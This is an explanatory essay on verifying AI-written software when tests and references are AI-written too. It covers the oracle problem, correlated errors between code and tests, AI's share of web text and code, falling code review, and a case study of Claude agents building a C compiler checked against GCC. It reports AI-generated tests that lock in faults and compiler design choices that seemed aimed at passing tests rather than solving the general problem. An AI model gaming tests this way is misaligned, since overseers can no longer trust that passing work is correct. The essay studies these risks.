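# Whether AI-written software can still be checked when the reference material is AI-written too

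## What software is checked against, and why it matters who made it

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it should. This requires a reference, something outside the program that defines the correct result, because a program can run smoothly and still compute the wrong thing. A reference may be a description of the task, a set of worked examples, an earlier program, a manual, or the judgement of someone who knows the subject.

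Until a few years ago, people wrote almost all programs and the reference material used to check them. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a growing share of both. They often work as coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little or no human input. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked how anybody can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests, and called this "the most consequential question in software development right now".

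### Five kinds of reference

Suppose a clothes shop in Massachusetts wants a function, a short piece of code, that takes the price of a garment and returns the sales tax. The state's rate is 6.25 per cent, but for clothing it applies only to the part of an item's price above $175. The Massachusetts Department of Revenue's guide *Sales and Use Tax* gives the example of a $200 suit, on which the tax is 6.25 per cent of $25, or $1.56.

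That guide can serve as a specification, a statement of what a program must do, written in ordinary language or in logic. Ordinary language is easy to write but also easy to misread. Many programs have no current specification of either kind. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject, Barr, Harman and colleagues write that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all".

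A test suite checks a program against specific cases instead of the description. Each case pairs an input with an expected result, and a computer runs them all automatically. For example, the tax should be nothing on a $150 jacket and $1.56 on a $200 coat. Some American states check sales-tax software this way. Under the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Testing Process for Certification of Service Providers and Automated Systems*, state tax offices send vendors "test decks", files of sample sales, and compare the vendors' answers with the ones they expect. The decks cover rounding, caps and thresholds, and include deliberate errors such as wrong addresses. Vendors get a new deck every quarter. The states do not check how a shop matches its own goods to the tax codes, so a vendor can pass every test while a shop using its software still taxes coats as handbags.

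The shop may also have an older program, such as the till software it has used for the past ten years. Somebody can run the same thousand prices through both programs and investigate every difference, without working out any right answers in advance. Programmers call this differential testing. It relies on the older program being right, an assumption that Barr and colleagues spell out for the related practice of testing a new version against the previous one. If both programs contain the same error, they give the same wrong result and the comparison doesn't reveal it.

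Software can also be checked against what a reader knows. An accountant looking over the code or a few receipts may notice something nobody wrote down, such as that the shop has started selling handbags, which Massachusetts taxes in full. Barr and colleagues treat the human tester as the final source of such information when all other sources are inadequate.

Finally, the world can serve as a reference, as when the tax office rejects the shop's return or a customer complains. Snopes' *LuLaRoe Faces Class Action Lawsuit Over Sales Tax Charges* (2017) describes a similar case at the American clothing company LuLaRoe. A customer in Pennsylvania, which does not tax clothing, had paid $35.16 in sales tax on about a dozen purchases in 2016. Her lawsuit alleged that the company's payment system calculated tax from the seller's location instead of the buyer's. By the end of 2017, customers in eleven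 states were alleging $8.3 million in overcharges, and the company was sending refunds. LuLaRoe blamed a former vendor, telling Total Retail that the vendor's system had misidentified where some customers were. The complaints exposed the wrong charges, but about a year late and without showing where in the software the fault lay.

### The oracle problem

Running the tax function takes a fraction of a second, but knowing what it should have returned is often hard. Testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a reference that one can run or consult automatically to judge whether a particular output is right. Older usage is looser, and William Howden's 1981 definition, quoted by the testing site DevelopSense, includes hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements. Many programs have no oracle that is easy to use. The only way to judge their output may be to redo the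 programs' work, by hand or through laborious judgement, according to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026).

A program that calculates sales tax is easy to check because anyone can redo the sum by hand. It is harder to check one that forecasts the weather or plans routes for a thousand vans. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which people would not need if they already had the answer.

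Writing a test's input is much easier than working out the expected answer, for people and for AI. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model, wrote tests from plain descriptions of programming tasks, and the researchers traced the cause of each wrong test by hand. On six of seven collections of tasks, roughly 80 to 91 per cent of the errors were in the expected answer, and the rest were in the input. The model is small and by now old, so the split between the two kinds of error is more informative than any error rate.

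Testers can catch some errors without knowing the correct answers, by checking relations that must hold between the answers. Under the Massachusetts rule, raising a price by one cent can never raise the tax by more than one cent. A program that breaks this relation is wrong, even if nobody has computed the tax on any garment. But somebody has to understand the rule to come up with the relation.

### Independence

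Here is a tax function by a programmer who has misunderstood the threshold:

```python
def sales_tax(price):
    if price <= 175:
        return 0
    return price * 0.0625
```

This function taxes the whole price of items above $175, so the tax on a $200 coat is $12.50 instead of $1.56. The mistake is a natural one because New York's rule works that way. The state exempts only clothing items that sell for less than $110 and taxes the full price of the rest, according to the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Lists of Exempt and Taxable Clothing, Footwear, and Items* (2023).

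Now the same programmer writes the tests, from the same understanding of the rule:

```python
assert sales_tax(150) == 0
assert sales_tax(200) == 12.50
```

Both tests pass, and so would a hundred more like them, but that would show only that the programmer had been consistent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general case, in which code, tests and expected outputs all come from one reading of a specification and so can be "mutually consistent and jointly wrong".

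The tests lack independence. A checker is independent of a programmer if the checker is no more likely to make mistakes on the cases the programmer got wrong than on other cases. An independent checker may still get many rules wrong, but is no more likely to get expensive coats wrong because the programmer did. When two parties make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance, their errors are correlated, and a second opinion is less useful than it seems. Engineers acted on this long before AI. Sion and April point to the old advice that programmers should not test their own work, and to standards for critical software that require verifiers to be separate from developers in technical work, management and funding.

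However, code and tests written by different people are not automatically independent. Doganay (2024), in *Massachusetts Clothing Tax Explained*, an article on a tax-software company's website, states in one place that a $200 coat "will be taxed on the full price" and in another that only $25 of the price is taxable. Nothing suggests that AI wrote the article. A programmer and a tester who had never met could both rely on the wrong sentence, and the software would then pass the test despite being wrong. The states' test decks are less exposed to this problem because their expected answers come from the offices that apply the law.

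### Four claims inside one worry

The worry about AI-written references bundles together four claims, which call for different evidence:

1. AI writes most new text and code.
2. AI comes to write the references as well.
3. Checks against those references lose their independence.
4. The text on which later models train gets worse.

AI could write every new line of a program while the test suite remained the one that people wrote years before, so the amount of AI-written code is weak evidence about who wrote the references. Even if AI wrote the references too, the checks might still work, provided that the code and the references contained different errors. Separately, language models learn from text, much of it from the web, and as earlier models produce more of that text, later ones may lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. This could happen even if every program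 had an excellent test suite. Shared training data could also weaken the checks. If an article with the wrong clothing rule entered every model's training data, models with no other connection may all make the same mistake.

The loss of independence has been measured directly to some extent, and it depends heavily on what the AI can see when it writes a test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) took 145 past changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code, without access to the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Such a test protects the fault, because it fails when somebody fixes the program. For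 the misread tax function, it would require a result of $12.50 for the coat. Only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent of the tests revealed the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 per cent of the harmful tests still protected their faults.

The faults were artificial, and the experiment assumes a developer who accepts the tests without checking them, so these percentages may not hold for careful teams. But the cause is quite general. Test generators of this type keep only tests that pass on the code they can see, which amounts to assuming that the code is right. In the research that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews, models that write expected results can usually see the program under test.

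Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had models write expected results from business requirements alone, without source code or examples. These expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test, as they should, although accuracy varied considerably between bugs and between models.

### Three positions

On one view, software loses an essential outside check when AI writes the reference material too. A person who writes a test for the tax function has usually learned something from outside the code, by reading the statute, telephoning the tax office or dealing with an angry customer. A model that derives the test from the code, or from web articles that another model wrote, may add no outside information, and then no later step removes an existing error. The field used to take for granted that people made its materials. Barr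 and colleagues, describing testers who collect realistic inputs from the web, note in passing that web page content "is generally the result of human effort". The loss would also be hard to see, because an AI-written test suite that shares the program's mistake produces the same clean pass as a good one. The obvious reply is that human references were often poor or missing. People also misread tax rules, and Barr and colleagues report that testers of many systems had neither a formal specification nor an automatic oracle.

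Others think that checking software has always depended on execution, proof and use, rather than on human prose. A crash is almost always a fault, whoever wrote the program or the manual. Leonardo de Moura emphasizes proof in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura created Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and so has a stake in the answer. De Moura argues that testing finds nothing when tests and code share wrong assumptions, whereas trying to prove a program correct requires making each assumption explicit. A slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification instead of prose, if AI then proves that a faster version is equivalent to it.

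The difficulty with this view is where the statement to be proved comes from. If the statement were that the function taxes the whole price once it exceeds $175, a proof of it would succeed. In the workflow de Moura describes, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into formal logic, so AI still writes part of the reference. De Moura also grants that who decides what "correct" means is not a purely technical question. Running the program has a similar limit, since it shows what the program does, not what the law requires. Customers' use of the program can reveal what the law requires, but, as LuLaRoe's customers found, only after they have paid.

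The remaining position is that AI systems can check one another well enough if people arrange the checking properly. StrongDM, the company that prompted Willison's question, already relies on AI to judge AI-written code. The trial by Sion and April offers some support. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them. They then measured how many of 46 faults the tests caught. The faults were chosen before the trial began, and each was a small change to a correct reference version of one of the services. The builder's tests caught 85.1 per cent of the faults on average. A second copy of the same model, which started afresh from the specification and saw the code only later, caught 95.4 per cent. The gain came from cases that the builder had programmed correctly but did not test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same checking role caught 85.1 per cent, the same as the builder,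 so using a different maker's model added nothing here. But with only one pair of models, the trial cannot separate the effect of a different maker from that of a weaker checker.

An AI also caught a human error in the same trial. The software Sion and April had written to run the tests was wrongly failing a whole class of them. The builder model exposed the fault by rejecting the resulting complaints and explaining why.

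The trial did not test the case of the misread tax rule, because the builder's programs were correct in every run and there was no shared misreading for a second model to catch. Other AI models, from Mistral and Qwen, wrote the specifications, hidden tests and faults for two of the three services. Another model reviewed this material, but no person did, and Sion and April acknowledge that it may share the biases of language models.

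## How much text and code AI already writes, and how much people still read

Published estimates of AI's share of web text range from 10 to 50 per cent. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things, and partly because the tools that detect AI text make mistakes.

The largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

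### A quarter of pages, unevenly spread

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web and supplies training text for most widely used language models. The pages came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text.

A simple random draw would have contained few pages from the most heavily linked sites. The researchers therefore ranked the sites in each scan by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. They split the ranking into six tiers and drew 20,000 sites per scan from across the tiers, including all of the roughly 900 sites in the top one. They then picked pages at random within each site and weighted the results so that each tier, language and type of site counted in proportion to its real number of pages.

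AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most linked-to sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least linked-to. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. The share was 33 per cent for pages in English only and 17 per cent for pages with no English.

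The differences between types of site matter most for checking software. AI text appeared on 29.5 per cent of .com pages, but on only about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. A programmer who looks up the clothing tax in the state's guide is much less likely to be reading AI text than one who relies on a company's blog, though this doesn't show which source is correct. The count also doesn't distinguish pages that AI wrote from scratch from those that a clerk wrote and AI tidied up.

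### How AI detectors err

Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so all these figures depend on AI detectors, classifiers that estimate from the wording whether AI wrote or edited a text. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

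Both kinds make errors in both directions. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of a sample therefore mixes AI pages that the detector caught with human pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

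true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of pages, with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The true share of pages with AI writing is then 0.09 / 0.69, or about 13 per cent. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote or helped write about 130, and the detector flagged 91 of them. It also flagged 9 of the 870 human pages, for a total of 100.

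Small changes in specificity can change the estimate a lot. At 95 per cent specificity, the same 10 per cent of flags would imply a true share of under 8 per cent, and at 90 per cent every flag could be a false alarm. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about whole websites. If AI dominated 5 per cent of sites and a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, about a sixth of the flagged sites would be human work. One site that the paper's own method wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that language models can predict it easily.

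Visokay and colleagues measured specificity by running their detectors on 30 web scans from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models, and counting every flag as a false alarm. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1 per cent of the human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, these false alarms would be counted as AI text. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

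We can tell from their dates alone that AI almost certainly did not write the old pages. Nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written, so the researchers had to estimate sensitivity from collections of text that other people had generated for the purpose, much of it with models from 2023. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the English AI text in one collection but only 36 per cent of the AI text in a multilingual one, so the figures for other languages are less reliable.

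Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model that makes the same kind of correction as the simple formula, but separately by language, page length, tier and type of site rather than once for the whole sample. The model also carries the uncertainty about error rates into the result. It assumes that the two detectors err independently, which the researchers tested. Of 1.77 million old English-language pages, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI text, however, the detectors tended to miss the same passages, so the 24 per cent estimate is probably somewhat too low.

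The model excludes the detector Pangram 4 because it comes from the same company as Open Pangram. Pangram 4 missed 36 per cent of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4 per cent of those that Open Pangram caught. Because the two detectors' errors overlap, counting Pangram 4 as separate evidence would have made the result look more certain than it was. The same problem arises when one AI model writes both a program and its tests.

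### Old pages and new pages

Other studies counted different sets of pages. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covered 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl and reported the share flagged by Open Pangram, without correction. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the earliest saved copy of pages in the Internet Archive, to catch them when they were new. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, covered only articles and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. He, Govindan and colleagues judged whole sites, using 15 pages from each.

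| Study | What it counts | When | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All archived pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All archived English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages newer than ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over one-third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
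| He, Govindan and colleagues | English sites, mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | At least 20.9% |

Some of these figures cover all the pages that exist at a given moment, and others cover only recently added pages. The web holds many pages from before ChatGPT, so AI text makes up a smaller share of all pages than of new ones. This explains how the Pew team could find AI text on 10 per cent of all pages and on over a third of the newer ones. It also means that AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new pages stays the same. For example, an archive of 1,000 human-written pages that gains 100 pages a year, half of them written by AI, is 4.5 per cent AI after one year and 11.5 per cent after three.

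In Graphite's data, AI wrote 36 per cent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and the share has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers held back because AI-written articles do badly in search results. Mixed authorship may hide some further growth. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI work, and Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten.

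The plateau in AI's share of new articles does not explain why its share of existing web pages is growing faster. If people replaced old pages at a steady rate, that growth would slow as the share of existing pages approached the share of new ones, but Visokay and colleagues found that the growth nearly doubled. Either the plateau is limited to articles, while AI spreads through shop pages and small firms' sites, or people are replacing and rewriting old pages faster than before.

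The difference between stock and flow also cannot explain why the Pew team found so much less AI text than Visokay and colleagues. Both measured the stock, in the same archive and only a month apart, and both used Open Pangram. For English pages, the Pew team's figure is 10 per cent, while Visokay and colleagues' is about a third. Ordinary detector errors are too small to explain this gap, since the worked example above only raises 10 per cent to 13.

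The most likely cause of the gap is a stricter cut-off. In 2021 the Pew team's version flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages, well below the false-alarm rate that Visokay and colleagues found. A stricter cut-off also misses more AI text, especially text that AI only edited. But it would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages to explain the whole gap, so differences in how the two teams selected pages may also contribute. Both teams found much less AI text on government and university sites than on commercial ones. The Pew team put the share there at about 1 per cent instead of 6, but its latest .gov figure is based on only around five flagged pages out of 669.

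Dolezal and colleagues checked factual claims in their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. They had only 33 months to compare, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI pages resembled one another more than human pages did, which matters mainly for training later models.

### Code that leaves no trace

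Programmers keep code in repositories, project archives that record each change (called a commit) with its author and a short message. This seems to make code easier to attribute than prose, but the record shows AI's contribution only if a tool or developer notes it.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for AI agents' accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags that developers add to their own names, and settings files for AI tools. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they found 850,157 commits in data up to autumn 2025. A search for the agent's account alone, the signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154, or about one in thirty.

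Other tools leave almost no trace in the commit record. A separate database credits OpenAI's Codex with 814,522 pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. But Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its mark, because merging a pull request often erases the agent's name. In late 2024, settings files for GitHub Copilot appeared in 92,276 projects, yet the tool left traces in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits.

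Any count of marked commits gives only a lower bound on AI-written commits. In projects with at least one marked AI commit, the share of commits marked as AI rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026, not counting routine bots. The figure omits unmarked AI code in those projects and doesn't cover projects with no marked commits.

The largest AI developers report much higher shares. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google and Microsoft each put the share at over 20 per cent. Companies that build AI tools probably use them more than a bank or a hospital does, so their figures are a poor guide to software in general.

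The evidence so far suggests that AI writes most new code at a few leading companies and perhaps half of new online articles. These counts cannot show how much of the reference material AI writes, because they don't separate tests from the code being tested.

### How much code people still review

Programmers have traditionally checked new code by running tests and having a colleague read it. Bodkin and colleagues measured how much colleagues still review code in open-source AI projects. They compared repositories from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and in the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests. For each pull request, they recorded whether a person other than the author had reviewed it and how many comments people had left on particular lines.

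The share of changes that got a review hardly moved. It stayed near 80 per cent for changes with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 points lower for changes with such signs, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The clear exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30 per cent. It fell to about 40 per cent when counting only repositories that were active throughout.

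The number of comments per thousand lines of code fell everywhere. By June 2026 it was at 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and at 46 per cent for other changes. Some of those other changes probably also contained AI code, since the researchers could detect AI use in only 17 per cent of all changes.

Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183 per cent. Nearly three times as much code, with a little under half as many comments per line, means slightly more comments in total. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

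Comments are also an imperfect measure of reading. Cleaner code needs fewer of them, and a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people have stopped understanding the code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Faults can stay in AI-written code when people don't read it carefully. Liu and colleagues describe a change to Intel's librealsense project in which Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer didn't fix the fault for more than three weeks. Across 302,600 commits with explicit AI marks, automatic code checkers found 484,366 problems, most of which concerned style or maintainability. Of the problems the researchers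 tracked, 22.7 per cent were still there in the latest version. The figures cover only AI commits, so they don't show whether human-written code does better.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test people's understanding by picking a piece of work and questioning those responsible for it, without AI help, as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it. If people failed to understand a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. No AI company has tried this yet.

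### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this squeeze will spread through the whole economy. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth shows / expert's experience

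Anyone who does the sum can see immediately whether the tax on one coat is right. The errors in LuLaRoe's sales-tax charges took about a year to come to light, and they accumulated in the meantime. Hiring a more experienced checker helps only if the wage rises by less than the gain in speed.

In this model, a task is safe to automate when AI does it more cheaply than a person and checking the result costs less than the company is willing to pay. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous. Competition pushes companies to use AI for them anyway, and other people bear some of the harm from unchecked errors. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of such tasks to grow because computing power grows faster than human expertise. Expertise may even shrink, since beginners acquire it through the routine work that AI takes over.

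Catalini and colleagues reject using AI to check AI's work as a shortcut that breeds false confidence, because the checker may share the writer's blind spots. In *Seeing real value from AI*, which Murray wrote about this work for MIT's business school, Catalini warns that companies that neglect checking are "accumulating hidden risk". The argument about blind spots is theoretical, and Sion and April's trial partly contradicts it. A fresh copy of the same model caught faults that the builder's tests had missed, though only in a case where the builder and checker did not share a misreading.

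The model also largely leaves out work that people can do once and use many times. An accountant who works out the correct tax on a thousand garments has produced a test suite. A computer can run it against every later version of the program in seconds, with almost no extra effort, however much code AI writes. Human time is still scarce, but it limits how many new references people can make more than how often they can use existing ones.

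## A C compiler written by AI and checked against an older compiler

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Few kinds of software have so much reusable reference material. Anyone who writes a new compiler for C, a language from the early 1970s, can try it on large test suites and millions of lines of working programs, and compare it with several mature compilers.

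*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, 2026) describes what AI agents achieved with these references. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running the then-new Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment because, he writes, the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

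### Finding one bad file in a kernel

At first the agents worked through test suites, each picking a different failing test. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database, and tried to compile it. Dividing the work this way failed with the Linux kernel because compiling it is one huge task. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

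Carlini's solution was to use GCC, a compiler that people have developed since the 1980s, as an oracle. The kernel consists of thousands of source files. A compiler translates them one at a time before another program joins the results, so two compilers can share the job. Carlini's test program worked as follows:

1. Choose most of the kernel's files at random and compile them with GCC.
2. Compile the remaining files with the new compiler.
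3. Join everything and see whether the kernel works.
4. If it works, look for the fault elsewhere. If it doesn't, recompile some of the new compiler's files with GCC and try again.

The test assumed only that GCC had compiled its files correctly. It didn't require comparing the two compilers' instructions directly, which would have been little use because two correct compilers can translate the same file differently.

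Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler mistranslates one of them. The new compiler compiles 512 files and GCC compiles the rest. If the kernel fails, the problem file is among the new compiler's 512; otherwise it is among GCC's. The next build cuts the candidates to 256, and the tenth leaves a single file, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Checking one file at a time could take more than a thousand builds. Each agent started from a different random selection of files, so the agents could also look for different faults at the same time.

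Halving can fail when two files break the kernel only in combination. For example, the new compiler's version of each file might use more memory than GCC's, and the kernel might have room for one such file but not both. About half the time, a random split puts the two files in different halves. The kernel then works when the new compiler compiles either half and GCC compiles the other, so halving can't narrow the search any further.

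Carlini found such pairs with delta debugging, a family of techniques for narrowing down the cause of a failure. One approach is to compile the whole second half of the files with the new compiler while repeatedly halving the first. The kernel then fails whenever the new compiler handles the bad file in the first half, so nine builds are enough to find that file. Nine more are enough to find the other file of the pair in the second half. Including the two builds in which each half worked alone, the search takes 20 builds instead of ten.

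### What the tests missed

People made almost everything that Carlini's agents checked their compiler against. GCC's developers wrote GCC and its "torture tests", small programs that are hard to compile correctly. Other programmers wrote Linux, SQLite and the other open-source programs. Shape of Code's *Finding links between gcc source code and the C Standard* (2025) describes the huge amount of open-source code as a new language specification, because compiling it into working programs has become an effective measure of a compiler's correctness.

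The new compiler did well by that measure. It also built the PostgreSQL database and the video game Doom, and it passed 99 per cent of most test suites, including the torture tests. But Carlini reports that it could not replace GCC in general. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. On x86 processors, the kernel's start-up code must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version took more than 60, so it called GCC for that part. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

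The compiler also had faults that the test suites had not revealed. According to its public bug tracker, it had miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from a generator called Csmith and 5 of 101 from another called YARPGen. A miscompiled program runs but does the wrong thing, usually without any warning. John Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. In one case, the compiler had treated numbers that can reach about 4.3 billion as if they never exceeded 2.1 billion, so it could choose a division shortcut that gave wrong answers. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new programs from each generator.

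In a later essay, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr wrote that 34 miscompilation bugs were "within easy reach", and argued that the compiler would not have had them if Carlini had included the two generators in the agents' tests. A generator can keep producing new cases, including ones that nobody thought to put in a fixed test suite.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the main open-source alternative to GCC, read the new compiler's source code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, and expected the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite. Regehr's experiment only partly supports this. The compiler did fail on unfamiliar programs, but after 11 fixes it handled hundreds of thousands of them. Regehr points out that it could easily have been too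 specialised to repair this way.

The random programs cover only part of C. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) warn that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler, not because no bugs remain. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones (2026) found that the compiler handled correct code well but was very poor at detecting faulty code. Jones attributes this to the model's training data, since most published C code contains few such errors. The choice of references may also have contributed, because a compiler that never rejected anything could still build working programs like Linux and SQLite.

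### What agreement between compilers shows

Programmers compared compilers with one another long before AI wrote any. William McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used differential testing, feeding randomly generated programs to several C compilers.

A disagreement doesn't show which compiler is wrong. Digital's engineers wanted to find bugs in their own compiler, but most of the bugs they found were in the compilers they compared it with. Sometimes neither compiler is wrong, because the C standard leaves some choices open. A person therefore had to examine each difference, after software had cut the test program from 500 or 600 lines to a few.

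Csmith made such comparisons far more productive. Yang, Chen and colleagues designed it to generate only programs with a single correct result, so any difference between compilers' results meant a bug (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). With three or more compilers, they could usually identify the faulty one by majority vote. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 to GCC's. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu miscompiled a comparison, treating 1 as greater than 255.

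GCC still has bugs. *GapForge* (2026), which tested GCC and LLVM with AI-generated programs, reports one new miscompilation in GCC and three in LLVM. A new compiler that matched GCC perfectly would reproduce its remaining bugs, and each would pass as correct in the comparison.

When two compilers run the same test program, there are four possibilities:

| Compiler A | Compiler B | What the tester sees |
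|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement |
| Right | Wrong | Disagreement |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Disagreement |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Agreement |

Only the last case hides a fault, so the comparison is more useful the rarer that case is. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, although they would have missed any mistake that all the compilers shared. They contrast this with an earlier experiment that found many shared mistakes among separately written programs. They explain the difference by saying that most compiler bugs arise while the compiler is working on its internal version of the program, which differs greatly from one compiler to another.

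### Is the new compiler independent of GCC?

Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access while they wrote it, but their model, Claude, had already learned from public code. Lattner writes that the training data clearly included GCC and LLVM and that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". The compiler's internal representation of a program also uses concepts and names familiar from LLVM.

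A model can copy a compiler's design without copying its mistakes. The bugs that Regehr found in the new compiler were the kind that a programmer might make without reading the C standard carefully, and Regehr could not recall ever finding a bug like them in GCC. GCC was right in these cases, so comparing the new compiler against it worked. GCC would have been a poor oracle if the model had mainly inherited its errors.

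This evidence is partly circular, since a comparison with GCC can reveal only mistakes that GCC doesn't share. YARPGen provides a separate check because it predicts the correct output of each program it generates, without a second compiler. The repaired compiler showed no errors on about 200,000 of these programs, which suggests that mistakes inherited from GCC are rare, at least in the part of C that YARPGen covers.

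### If the older compiler is AI-written too

If the next AI-written compiler could be checked only against Carlini's, and both treated large numbers as small ones in the same division, the compiled programs would print the same wrong answer and the test would pass. Yang and colleagues credit the lack of shared errors to the variety of compilers' internal designs. That variety might also shrink, because models that learned from the same public compilers could keep reproducing the same design. Running two AI-written compilers from different models on the same random programs, and comparing the results with GCC's, would show how often they make the same mistakes.

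Later projects still use the older references. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, had agents write a C compiler called jcc for $44.38 in model charges. They checked it against existing test suites and, using programs generated by Csmith, against Clang, LLVM's C compiler. At first jcc passed on 61 of 100 programs. After repairs it passed on 93, and the other seven timed out under Clang too.

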